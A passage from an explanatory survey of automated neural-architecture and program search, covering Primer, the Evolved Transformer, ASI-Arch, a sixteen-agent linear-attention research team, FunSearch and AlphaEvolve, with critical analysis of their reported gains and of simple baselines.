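| Spherical | 48.23 | 47.42 | 45.21 |
| CIFARTile | 7.72 | 10.34 | 9.09 |
| Chesseract | 31.17 | 36.59 | 34.59 |
| NinaPro | 6.37 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| Darcy Flow | 8 | 5.73 | 6.57 |
| Language | 2.08 | 1.64 | 2.10 |

The evolutionary search significantly improved the seed on the first three tasks and did not help on the others. On average, the full system beat the best published result on two of the six tasks. It practically tied on Language, where the single run had suggested a large lead, with an error of 0.49%. The published figures have an advantage on some tasks because they are the best of several methods. They also come from other groups with different training procedures and budgets.

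Jeong and colleagues avoided some of the flaws in earlier work by separating the training recipe from the architecture. For each of the six tasks, they kept the first architecture the model proposed and let the model improve only the recipe over 160 tests. On CIFARTile, this lowered the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while changing the architecture as well lowered it to 11.2%. Architecture mattered more than the recipe on five of the six tasks. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite, but in a search space where nearly every architecture was already good.

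Inside the space the language model had built, evolutionary search and random search each won on three of the six tasks. The choice of space made a much larger difference. On CIFARTile, 160 random draws from the model's space led to an error of 11.3%, compared with 69.1% for the 1,000 draws from einspace. The model in effect did the job of the human experts who designed the DARTS space, using knowledge from the research literature. For Darcy Flow, all three Claude models the group tried proposed versions of the Fourier neural operator, which people had already developed.

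The quality of the space also limited what the later search could find. Sonnet's alternatives for the main layers of its Darcy Flow network all mixed information in the same way, so the evolutionary search had no meaningful choice there. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, included a simpler kind of layer among its alternatives, and the search selected it and improved the network. Some of the alternatives from a smaller model, Qwen3.6, were defective, and the evolutionary search made that model's results worse on five of the six tasks.

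## Searching for language-model architectures

Most of the architecture searches described so far were for image networks. Researchers have also searched for better versions of the transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens. Its main component, self-attention, computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. A language model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the match scores into percentages, and uses those as weights to average the values. In "The dog chased its tail", the query for "its" might match the key for "dog" best, so the result would consist mostly of the value for "dog". Each token then passes through a feed-forward block, which is two ordinary layers with an activation function between them.

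### The Evolved Transformer

In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Le and Liang ran an evolutionary search over a large space of architectures based on recent human designs for processing sequences. They scored candidates directly on a standard English–German translation task instead of a smaller proxy task. To make this practical, they filled the first population with copies of the transformer. They also stopped training very weak candidates early and gave promising ones more computation (Google, *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures*, 2019).

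According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the design the search produced sends text along two paths, one using self-attention and the other convolution. For text, a convolution computes a weighted sum of a token and its neighbours, so it can handle local patterns while attention connects distant words.

The large version set a record for the task, scoring 29.8 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. A smaller version matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. But much of the large version's lead came from comparison with an old baseline. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for a plain transformer based on work from 2018. It also describes training one large transformer that contained many smaller ones and searching at random among those. The best of them scored 29.7.

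*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the evolutionary search, which ran on 200 of Google's TPU chips, at up to $150,000. The paper's own gradient-based search cost about $1,250 and found a design that did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

### Primer

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched at a lower level. Each candidate was a program for the block of layers that a language model repeats, written with simple operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Self-attention was not one of the operations, though a program could build it from them. In this space, 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, unlike in the image spaces where almost any random design worked well. The search again had to start from copies of the transformer.

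The evaluator gave every candidate the same training budget, nominally 24 hours on one chip, and measured its perplexity. A change that made each training step slower could still score better if the model needed sufficiently fewer steps. Early stopping and shorter runs cut the average test to about 1.1 hours, so the roughly 25,000 candidates took about three years of chip time.

The winning program contained many changes to the transformer, including some that did nothing, such as multiplying certain values by −1.12. One change, sharing weights between queries and keys, generally made results worse. So and colleagues ran ablations in two codebases, and two changes helped most consistently:

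- **Squared ReLU.** The feed-forward block squares the output of ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 still gives 0.
- **Short convolutions.** After computing each query, key and value, the network mixes it with those of the two preceding tokens. A key can then carry information about a short phrase instead of a single token.

Both components had precedents. Researchers had studied powers of ReLU in 2016, and others had put similar convolutions into transformers, though So and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either in quite this way. They also found a partial explanation for squared ReLU. It is equivalent to a gated layer that uses ReLU in its gate and one set of weights for both of its sums. Both sums then have the same value, z, and the output is z × max(z, 0), which is squared ReLU.

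So and colleagues report that Primer matched the final quality of T5, a Google transformer, with 4.2 times less compute. They also compared it with an improved transformer that used SwiGLU and a newer way of rescaling the numbers between layers. Each network had about 537 million weights, and the table shows the computation each needed, in thousands of chip-hours.

| Perplexity reached | Original T5 | Strengthened transformer | Primer |
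|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 12.69 | – | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| 12.35 | – | – | 17.3 |

The strengthened transformer already needed 3.4 times less compute than T5 to reach a perplexity of 13.25, and Primer reduced this by a further factor of only 1.2. The factor rose to 2 at a perplexity of 12.69 because the strengthened transformer was near the end of its training. Perplexity falls very slowly at that stage, so even a slightly better network reaches the same point much sooner. Researchers can inflate such savings by training the baseline for longer than necessary, as So and colleagues warn. With nearly equal compute, Primer's perplexity was 2.7% lower, a useful gain but much less striking than a fourfold saving.

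Primer's gain transferred to other datasets, chips and codebases, and to models with 1.9 billion weights. At that size, Primer needed a third of the compute to match a transformer with GELU, but that baseline had no gating. In transformers that process a whole passage before generating text, Primer did no better than the strengthened transformer.

### Linear attention

More recent searches have concentrated on linear attention, an alternative to self-attention that needs less computation. Self-attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention instead stores information about earlier tokens in a matrix of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, a fixed-size memory must eventually overwrite or blur some of what it holds.

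In the simplest version, each token adds its key and value to the matrix, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves the value. Suppose a text first links a key to the value 3 and later links the same key to 5. Simple addition would make the matrix return 8. DeltaNet, a human design, first computes what the matrix returns for the key, then adds only the difference, 5 − 3 = 2, so the matrix returns 5. Gated DeltaNet also makes the memory fade at a learned rate. Mamba2, from a related family of designs, also has a memory that fades at a rate the network computes from the text.

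### ASI-Arch

In the ASI-Arch system, language models propose, test and analyse linear-attention architectures. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe it in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), having first presented it under the title "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". The system repeats four steps.

1. A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and relevant entries from a summary of about 100 papers on linear attention. It writes new code for the layer and gives a reason for the change.

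2. Other checks reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, too slow on long texts, or able to see future tokens.

3. The system trains a network of 20 million weights with the new layer and corrects errors in the code. The score averages three parts: the improvement in loss over DeltaNet, the improvement on standard tests, and a language model's opinion of the design.

4. A language model compares the results with those of related designs and writes an analysis for later rounds.

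The system ran 1,773 experiments at this size. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and called 105 of them state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours. Averaged over 14 tests, the best design scored 52.01, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2. The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34, which is the basis for the claim that the new design's gain was nearly three times as large.

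### How much of the gain is real

A baseline that 76% of candidates can beat is not demanding. Xu and colleagues also emphasise that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This does not show that the search was improving, because a proposer that learned nothing would produce the same trend if its designs passed the tests at a constant rate.

The results for Gated DeltaNet suggest that the test scores are noisy. On the seven tests used at all three sizes, it was 0.4 points ahead of DeltaNet with 20 million weights, 0.9 ahead with 340 million and 0.9 behind with 1.3 billion. Two of the 14 tests at the largest size account for its entire deficit, although a design may really get worse as it grows. Without those two tests, Gated DeltaNet would lead by 0.3 points. It trailed by 5 points on one of them, which is a difference of only six answers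 if the test has 120 questions, as the scores suggest. The comparison doesn't report the spread between training runs, and a lead of 0.97 points is not much larger than these swings.

Selection probably also inflated the figure. ASI-Arch had used eight of the 14 tests during the search, and on those the best design led DeltaNet by 1.52 points. On the six new tests it led by 0.25. For all five finalists, the average lead was 0.77 on the old tests and 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues take the lead on the new tests as evidence against overfitting. It is encouraging that some lead remained, but the drop is what one would expect if part of the original lead was luck. The new tests may also be less sensitive to architecture.

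Perplexity is better evidence because it averages over many tokens instead of counting correct answers. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best design reached a perplexity of 15.77, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2. All five finalists clearly beat DeltaNet, so they probably model text better for a given amount of training data.

The finalists trained more slowly than DeltaNet, processing between 3,426 and 4,168 tokens per second compared with its 5,063. DeltaNet could therefore train on 21 to 48% more text in the same time. The comparison doesn't account for this difference because all the models trained on the same amount of text. The finalists also needed more memory.

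### Where ASI-Arch's ideas came from

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to classify the origin of each idea in the 1,773 designs. It attributed 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's analyses of its own experiments and 10.1% to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments rose to 44.8% and the share from original invention fell to 6.6%. These classifications are only a rough guide, since a language model may not recognise an old idea in new words. Still, the best designs mostly combined gating with convolutions and rarely used the more exotic mechanisms found in other designs.

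The share from experiments suggests that the system did more than rearrange the papers it was given. Xu and colleagues tested this by having the system summarise its best designs as general rules, mainly about gating and choosing between several paths, and apply them to three other architectures. At 340 million weights, the gains were 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA's gain is substantial, but it started about two points behind the others and only caught up with them. The two small gains are hard to distinguish from luck because the system selected each winning variant from several candidates.

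These results don't include a comparison with random proposals. ASI-Arch was compared with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, using the same language model and 120 attempts for each. ASI-Arch lowered the training loss by 6.4% relative to DeltaNet, while OpenEvolve lowered it by 0.9%. However, 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a usable design, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's, so part of ASI-Arch's advantage came from having about 45 candidates to choose from instead of 10.

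### A team of sixteen AI agents

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer experiments and a stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sixteen copies of the model worked as a research team. Each copy received about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, compression of data streams, or computer memory. The team had 80 iterations, with one proposal in each.

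For each proposal, an agent had to state a hypothesis and an outcome that would count against it. Two reviewing agents could reject the proposal. If it passed, another agent implemented it, and the system trained a network of about 150 million weights from scratch. Every design got the same total computation, so a design that needed more computation per token was trained on less text. The system rejected any design whose training steps took over 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. These conditions are stricter than ASI-Arch's. The agent then recorded what it had learned in private notes and in records shared with the team.

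After every agent had had one turn, a formula chose who went next:

average reward + 0.25 × √(ln(total turns) / own turns)

An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the team's best so far, and older turns counted for less. After 30 team turns, an agent with four turns and an average reward of 0.10 scores 0.10 + 0.23 = 0.33, where 0.23 is a bonus for uncertainty. An agent with one unrewarded turn scores 0.46 and goes first, because there is less evidence of what it can do.

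The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), which controls erasing and writing separately. The team's best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector to GDN2's matrix. The vector contributes the same amount to every query, like the constant in the equation of a line, while the matrix's output depends on the query. When a new token arrives, the two together predict its value, and CFDN corrects the vector before the matrix. For example, if the matrix predicts 6 and the vector adds 1 when the value is 10, the error is 3. If correcting the vector removes a tenth of that error, CFDN then corrects the matrix using the remaining 2.7.

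Four agents contributed to this design in turn. The first added the vector, building on a human paper from the same year. The second let the network learn the reference point from which the matrix measures its keys, and the third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections to allow for that shift. A later revision, which corrected the matrix first, improved perplexity but worsened reasoning and retrieval. The fourth agent used this failure to argue for the opposite order. This process is closer to the hypothesis-driven search described earlier than to blind trial and error.

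The table compares CFDN with GDN2 in the full evaluation. The synthetic retrieval tests hide facts in long texts and ask for them.

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
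| Synthetic retrieval (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real documents (%) | – | – | 32.52 | 33.41 |

The lower perplexity carried over to the larger model, though the WikiText gain shrank from 3.1% to 1.9%. The other gains are less certain. All models used a single random seed. At 1.3 billion weights, CFDN's 1.9-point lead on common-sense questions shrinks to 0.6 points against Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the other designs on those questions. On synthetic retrieval, CFDN beat GDN2 in six of 14 settings, lost in six and tied in two.

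CFDN led GDN2 on retrieval by 21 points during the search (50.0% to 28.9%), but by only 4 points in the full evaluation. The quick test used in the search gave the model the first token of the answer and kept supplying correct tokens, while the full test made the model write the answer itself. On the simplest task with texts of 4,096 tokens, CFDN scored 98% on the quick test and 1% on the full one. Judging by the published scores, retrieval accounted for about three-quarters of CFDN's advantage in the search, so the team chose CFDN largely on the basis of a misleading measurement.

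### What the ablations establish

Other systems, such as AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design (2026), pool designs from agents that search independently. Liu and colleagues removed one feature at a time to test whether organising the agents as a team helps. The score is the average improvement over GDN2 in loss, common-sense questions and retrieval, each divided by a fixed scale.

| Version | Best score | Designs that beat the one they built on |
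|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No specialist backgrounds | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
| Equal turns for all agents | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three features help. The best scores support this, but each comes from one run, depends on a single design out of more than 60, and was heavily influenced by the quick retrieval test. But in the last column, which uses many designs from each run, the full team improved on an earlier design 22% of the time, less often than the versions without backgrounds (29%) or with equal turns (33%). A better starting design is harder to improve, which may explain some of the difference. Only removing private memory looks harmful by both measures. Repeating each version several times would show whether the full team finds better designs or was lucky once.

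In another ablation, Liu and colleagues scored designs on perplexity alone. The winner had a lower LAMBADA perplexity than CFDN (46.40 against 52.33) but did worse on WikiText, common-sense questions and retrieval. The choice of evaluator strongly affected what the search found, as it had in the searches for activation functions and optimizers.

### Recombination and adoption

Every design in these searches combines parts that people already had. The Evolved Transformer put convolution beside attention, and ASI-Arch's finalists added gates and extra paths to DeltaNet. CFDN's most distinctive feature is that it corrects the vector before the matrix. By its published formulas, this order reduces the matrix's correction by less than 1% at the start of training, and always by less than 16%, compared with correcting both at once.

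Human designs in this family are also recombinations. Gated DeltaNet, for example, combines the delta rule with gating. Most changes people have proposed to the transformer have not transferred well either. These searches therefore resemble routine human research, but none has produced an idea comparable to those that opened up the field, such as self-attention or replacing it with a fixed-size memory.

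Primer's short convolutions now appear in standard designs. GDN2 applies a convolution of width four after computing its queries, keys and values, as Primer does, and then applies Swish. Its designers may have taken the convolution from elsewhere, since some transformers already used convolutions before Primer. ASI-Arch's designs seem to have had less influence. Xu and colleagues released all 105, but when Liu and colleagues searched for linear-attention designs in 2026, they started from GDN2 and compared their result only with GDN2, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. CFDN dates from October 2026, so it is too early to judge much about its value from its adoption.

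## AlphaEvolve: how a language model is used inside evolutionary search

ASI-Arch and the team of sixteen agents used language models to propose network designs. The same approach can work for any program that an automatic test can score. Google DeepMind built two general systems of this kind, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. The 2026 search for activation functions used AlphaEvolve.

### How FunSearch works

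Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to problems including the cap set problem. The goal of this problem is to collect as many lists of n digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, without including three different lists that add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Including (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). For n = 8, there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to check.

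People wrote most of the program, which starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch could change only the function that assigns priorities. At first, this function gave every list the same priority. The search then repeats five steps.

1. The system picks two earlier programs from its database, favouring short ones with high scores.

2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and adds the first line of a version 2.

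3. A language model writes the rest of version 2.

4. The evaluator runs the new program and measures the size of its cap set. It discards programs that crash, take too long or break the rule.

5. The system stores the remaining programs in the database with their scores, where they can become parents.

The database is divided into groups called islands, and both parents come from the same island. Every so often, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from the remaining islands. This prevents variants of one early success from taking over the database. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the search improves only because the examples in the prompt get better.

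After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any found before. The team simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction. In a related problem, they noticed that the best function treated 12 positions as four groups of three. This symmetry helped them construct sets well beyond the first result, so in this case people learned a principle from the search's results.

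### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) kept this loop but gave the language model more information and freedom. The user marks which parts of the code may change and supplies an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Each prompt contains the program to improve, other programs from the database with their scores, and any background the user adds, such as equations or research papers. A language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and these evolve in a separate database.

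The model usually replies with edits, each quoting some lines of code and giving their replacement. In one illustrative example, the program trains a small image-recognition network. The model's reply replaces the optimizer Adam with AdamW and increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six. Most replies come from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes occasional better suggestions.

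The evaluator can test programs in stages, so weak ones fail on easy cases before they use much computation. The database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type. For example, it might keep the best short program even if a longer one scores higher.

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
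| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Testing one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Can take hours on many chips at once |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or more |
| Larger language models | No benefit | Clear benefit |

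The number of samples is a poor measure of how much computation a search uses. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions, but it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one program. At that limit, 5,000 tests would take 500,000 hours, while a million tests with a limit of 20 minutes each would take at most about 330,000 hours. Most tests are much shorter than these limits.

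The comparison also doesn't show which change reduced the number of samples, since the systems differ in many ways. In ablations on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small language model, without background in the prompt, or without evolution. A larger model may have helped AlphaEvolve more than FunSearch because its knowledge is more useful for editing a long program with background material than for completing a ten-line function.

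### Programs that build and programs that search

A program can build a solution directly or search for one. Circle packing, the toy problem described earlier, shows the difference. AlphaEvolve's task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square, again to maximize the sum of their radii.

A program that builds a solution might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid, so their radii sum to 2.5. It could then fit the last circle, with a radius of about 0.041, into a gap between four others, bringing the sum to 2.541. A program that searches could start from this arrangement, repeatedly move and resize the circles, and keep the changes that increase the sum. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635.

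For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved programs that search for a solution. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Early programs often made large gains from a crude start and later ones made fine adjustments, so several programs could contribute to the final solution. The team suspects that programs that build a solution directly work better when the best solution is highly symmetric, and that search programs work better when it isn't.

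Evolving a program that searches for a solution, instead of one that builds it directly, can also limit what people learn from the code. FunSearch's cap-set program built its solution, so its code revealed some of the solution's structure. A search program's code describes how to look for a good arrangement, which may not explain why the arrangement is good. Such a program can also test a very large number of arrangements in its 1,000 seconds, so much of the work may be brute force inside a procedure that a language model wrote.

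### Engineering results at Google

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on Google's own computing systems. The table lists what people supplied and what Google reported. A kernel is a low-level program for a common calculation on a particular chip. Gemini is Google's main family of language models.

| Task | People supplied | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | The rule in use and a simulator with past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
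| Splitting up matrices in a kernel used to train Gemini | Matrix sizes from real use and timing on TPU chips | Kernel 23% faster on average than with an expert-designed rule, Gemini training time 1% lower |
| Running attention on graphics processors | Code from a compiler and a check against the original's output | Kernel 32% faster, steps before and after it 15% faster, for one configuration |
| Simplifying a circuit in a TPU chip | A highly optimized design and checks that it still works | Unnecessary bits removed |

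The data-centre result concerns stranded capacity. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, even if its processors are idle. Google's scheduler sends each job to the available machine with the highest priority, and AlphaEvolve found this formula for the priority:

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 8 GB free, both shares are 0.5 and the priority is −3. On a machine with 4 cores and 40 GB free, m is 0.1 and the priority is −5.8. The job therefore goes to the first machine, where it uses equal shares of the free processors and memory. Engineers can read and understand this rule, which was one reason Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The team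 tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured the 0.7% after introducing it across all of Google's data centres.

The two figures for Gemini are consistent. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time. The search used half of the matrix sizes, and the team kept the other half for testing. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly sped up the training of its own successors. Novikov and colleagues call these gains moderate and say that each round of such improvement takes months.

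The circuit result made less difference, since other design tools independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

All these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them on its machines. But the evaluator could measure speed directly, as in the architecture searches for phones. It timed the Gemini kernel on the real chips, so the team didn't need a proxy task. The gains are small percentages of very large totals, so they are valuable even if the ideas behind them are modest.

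### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The usual method for 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Such methods replace some multiplications with additions. A simple example is multiplying complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four multiplications to compute directly. Three are enough, because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. For 2 + 3i and 4 + 5i, the three products are 8, 15 and 5 × 9 = 45, which give −7 + 22i.

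In a Strassen-type method, each multiplication combines a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries with a weighted sum of the second's. Another 16 weights determine how much the product contributes to each entry of the final matrix. A method with 48 multiplications, each with 48 weights, has 2,304 weights in total, and they must satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations.

People gave AlphaEvolve a description of this problem and a standard program that adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The evaluator ran each new version of the program from several random starting points. It recorded the smallest number of multiplications that worked and how often the program achieved it. After fifteen rounds of edits, the program found a method with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers as weights. The edits replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise, and penalised weights that were far from whole or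 half numbers. Most of these techniques were already familiar, but people had not found this method with them.

The evaluator rounded the weights to integers or half-integers, so the solution satisfies the equations exactly. Luck may help a search find such a solution, but it cannot make the result look better than it is, as it can with a network's accuracy.

The team tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It beat the best known method on 14, matched it on 38 and did worse on two. The 4×4 result needed no special hints, but for some other sizes the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

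Novikov and colleagues describe the 4×4 result as the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years "in this setting". Its 48 multiplications were a record only among methods that can be applied recursively to larger matrices and don't rely on arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. For that arithmetic, DeepMind's more specialised system AlphaTensor had already found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022. Novikov and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that other methods use fewer than 49 but can't be applied recursively. Recursion treats blocks of a large matrix as single entries, and the product of two blocks can depend on their order, so a method that assumes ab = ba works for numbers but not for blocks.

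Recursion also compounds a small saving. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes six levels of the 4×4 method, so using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level saves about 12% in total. But this advantage originally applied only to matrices of complex numbers. For real matrices, the method would be slower, because its complex weights turn most of the multiplications into complex ones, each of which takes three real multiplications.

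Within about a month, Dumas and Pernet (2025) removed this drawback in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a transformation that preserves the equations and turns AlphaEvolve's complex weights into ordinary fractions. Their version works in any number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. The same technique worked for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix. In March 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presented a version with better numerical accuracy. The search found a solution that people could improve by reasoning about its symmetries. It did not show why 48 multiplications are enough or whether fewer would do, and nobody knows the minimum even for 3×3 matrices.

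### Later uses

Other groups soon built open-source systems with a similar loop, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another such system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The two systems did not have equal computation, but the result suggests that the approach does not depend on Google's own software.

Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that users must supply working code and the measures for scoring it, and that a plain-language description is not enough. It advises against using AlphaEvolve for linear programming and similar problems, which existing algorithms solve exactly.

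*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, cites work that used it to establish new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best route in the travelling salesman problem. According to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, DeepMind also used it to raise the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each. The bound for R(3,13) rose from 60 to 61, which means there can be a group of 60 people in which no three all know each other and no 13 are all strangers. Some of the evolved search programs started from Paley graphs, highly regular networks that mathematicians already used for such problems.

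*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to optimize hardware calculations on data that remain encrypted throughout. A programmer gives the system an initial program, an evaluator and instructions based on expert advice. The evolutionary search then runs automatically.

Writing these inputs can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out of the problem description only after seeing the first results.

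## Is a language model inside the search more than brute force?

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, either the language model or the evolutionary procedure around it could be responsible for the results. Researchers can measure what the evolutionary procedure adds by removing it and asking the same model for many programs. They can measure what the model adds by replacing it with a weaker model or random edits.

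### Sampling without evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple methods that never select programs by score during the search. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to a language model 2,000 times, runs every program and keeps the best, which makes it random search with a language model as the sampler. Sequential conditioned sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20, so the model can build on them. Each run lasts ten rounds, and six separate runs produce 1,200 programs in total.

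The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. It uses several language models, keeps separate populations of programs, and chooses parent programs based on their scores and diversity. Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the runs. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, a budget of $20 per problem, and the same prompts, which contained little mathematical advice.

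The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. Three of them need some explanation:

- **Kissing number.** How many equal spheres can touch a central one? For circles in a plane the answer is six. The problem here has 11 dimensions.
- **Minimum overlap.** Split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of the first and a member of the second occurs too often. For 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences, but {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce −2 twice. The score is the highest count divided by n, as n becomes very large.
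- **First autocorrelation inequality.** Choose a distribution for a random number between −1/4 and 1/4 so that the sum of two independent draws has the lowest possible peak density. If all values are equally likely, the peak is 2.

The table shows six of the nine problems. Higher is better in the first three rows, and lower is better in the rest. The human records predate AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Human record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
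|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| First autocorrelation | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

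Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Letting the model see earlier programs therefore seems to have helped a little, but ShinkaEvolve's added complexity brought no clear further gain.

On four of the nine problems, the comparison shows only which method gets further on a small budget, which may not be the method that would eventually make a discovery. No $20 run on these four reached even the old human record. AlphaEvolve had beaten that record on all nine problems, probably with much more computation and expert advice. The gap was largest on the kissing number, where AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres and both baselines found 438. Still, the budget was normal for this kind of system, as ShinkaEvolve's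 developers had spent about $12 on their circle-packing run.

ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem. Gideoni and colleagues could estimate the role of luck for independent sampling, because any subset of its 2,000 programs amounts to a smaller run. For example, if five of the 2,000 are good enough, a random half contains at least one of them about 97% of the time. A single evolutionary run can't be split this way, because each program depends on earlier ones.

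### The effect of hints

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much ShinkaEvolve's prompt contributed to its results. The standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as using circles of different sizes, placing larger ones near the centre, and using an optimization routine to find the best radii once the centres are fixed. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt.

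With only three runs of each kind, four successes in six would split this way about one time in five even if the hints made no difference. But another experiment points in the same direction. Independent sampling found the same packing within 1,000 samples when Gideoni and colleagues gave it a function that calculates the exact best radii for given centres.

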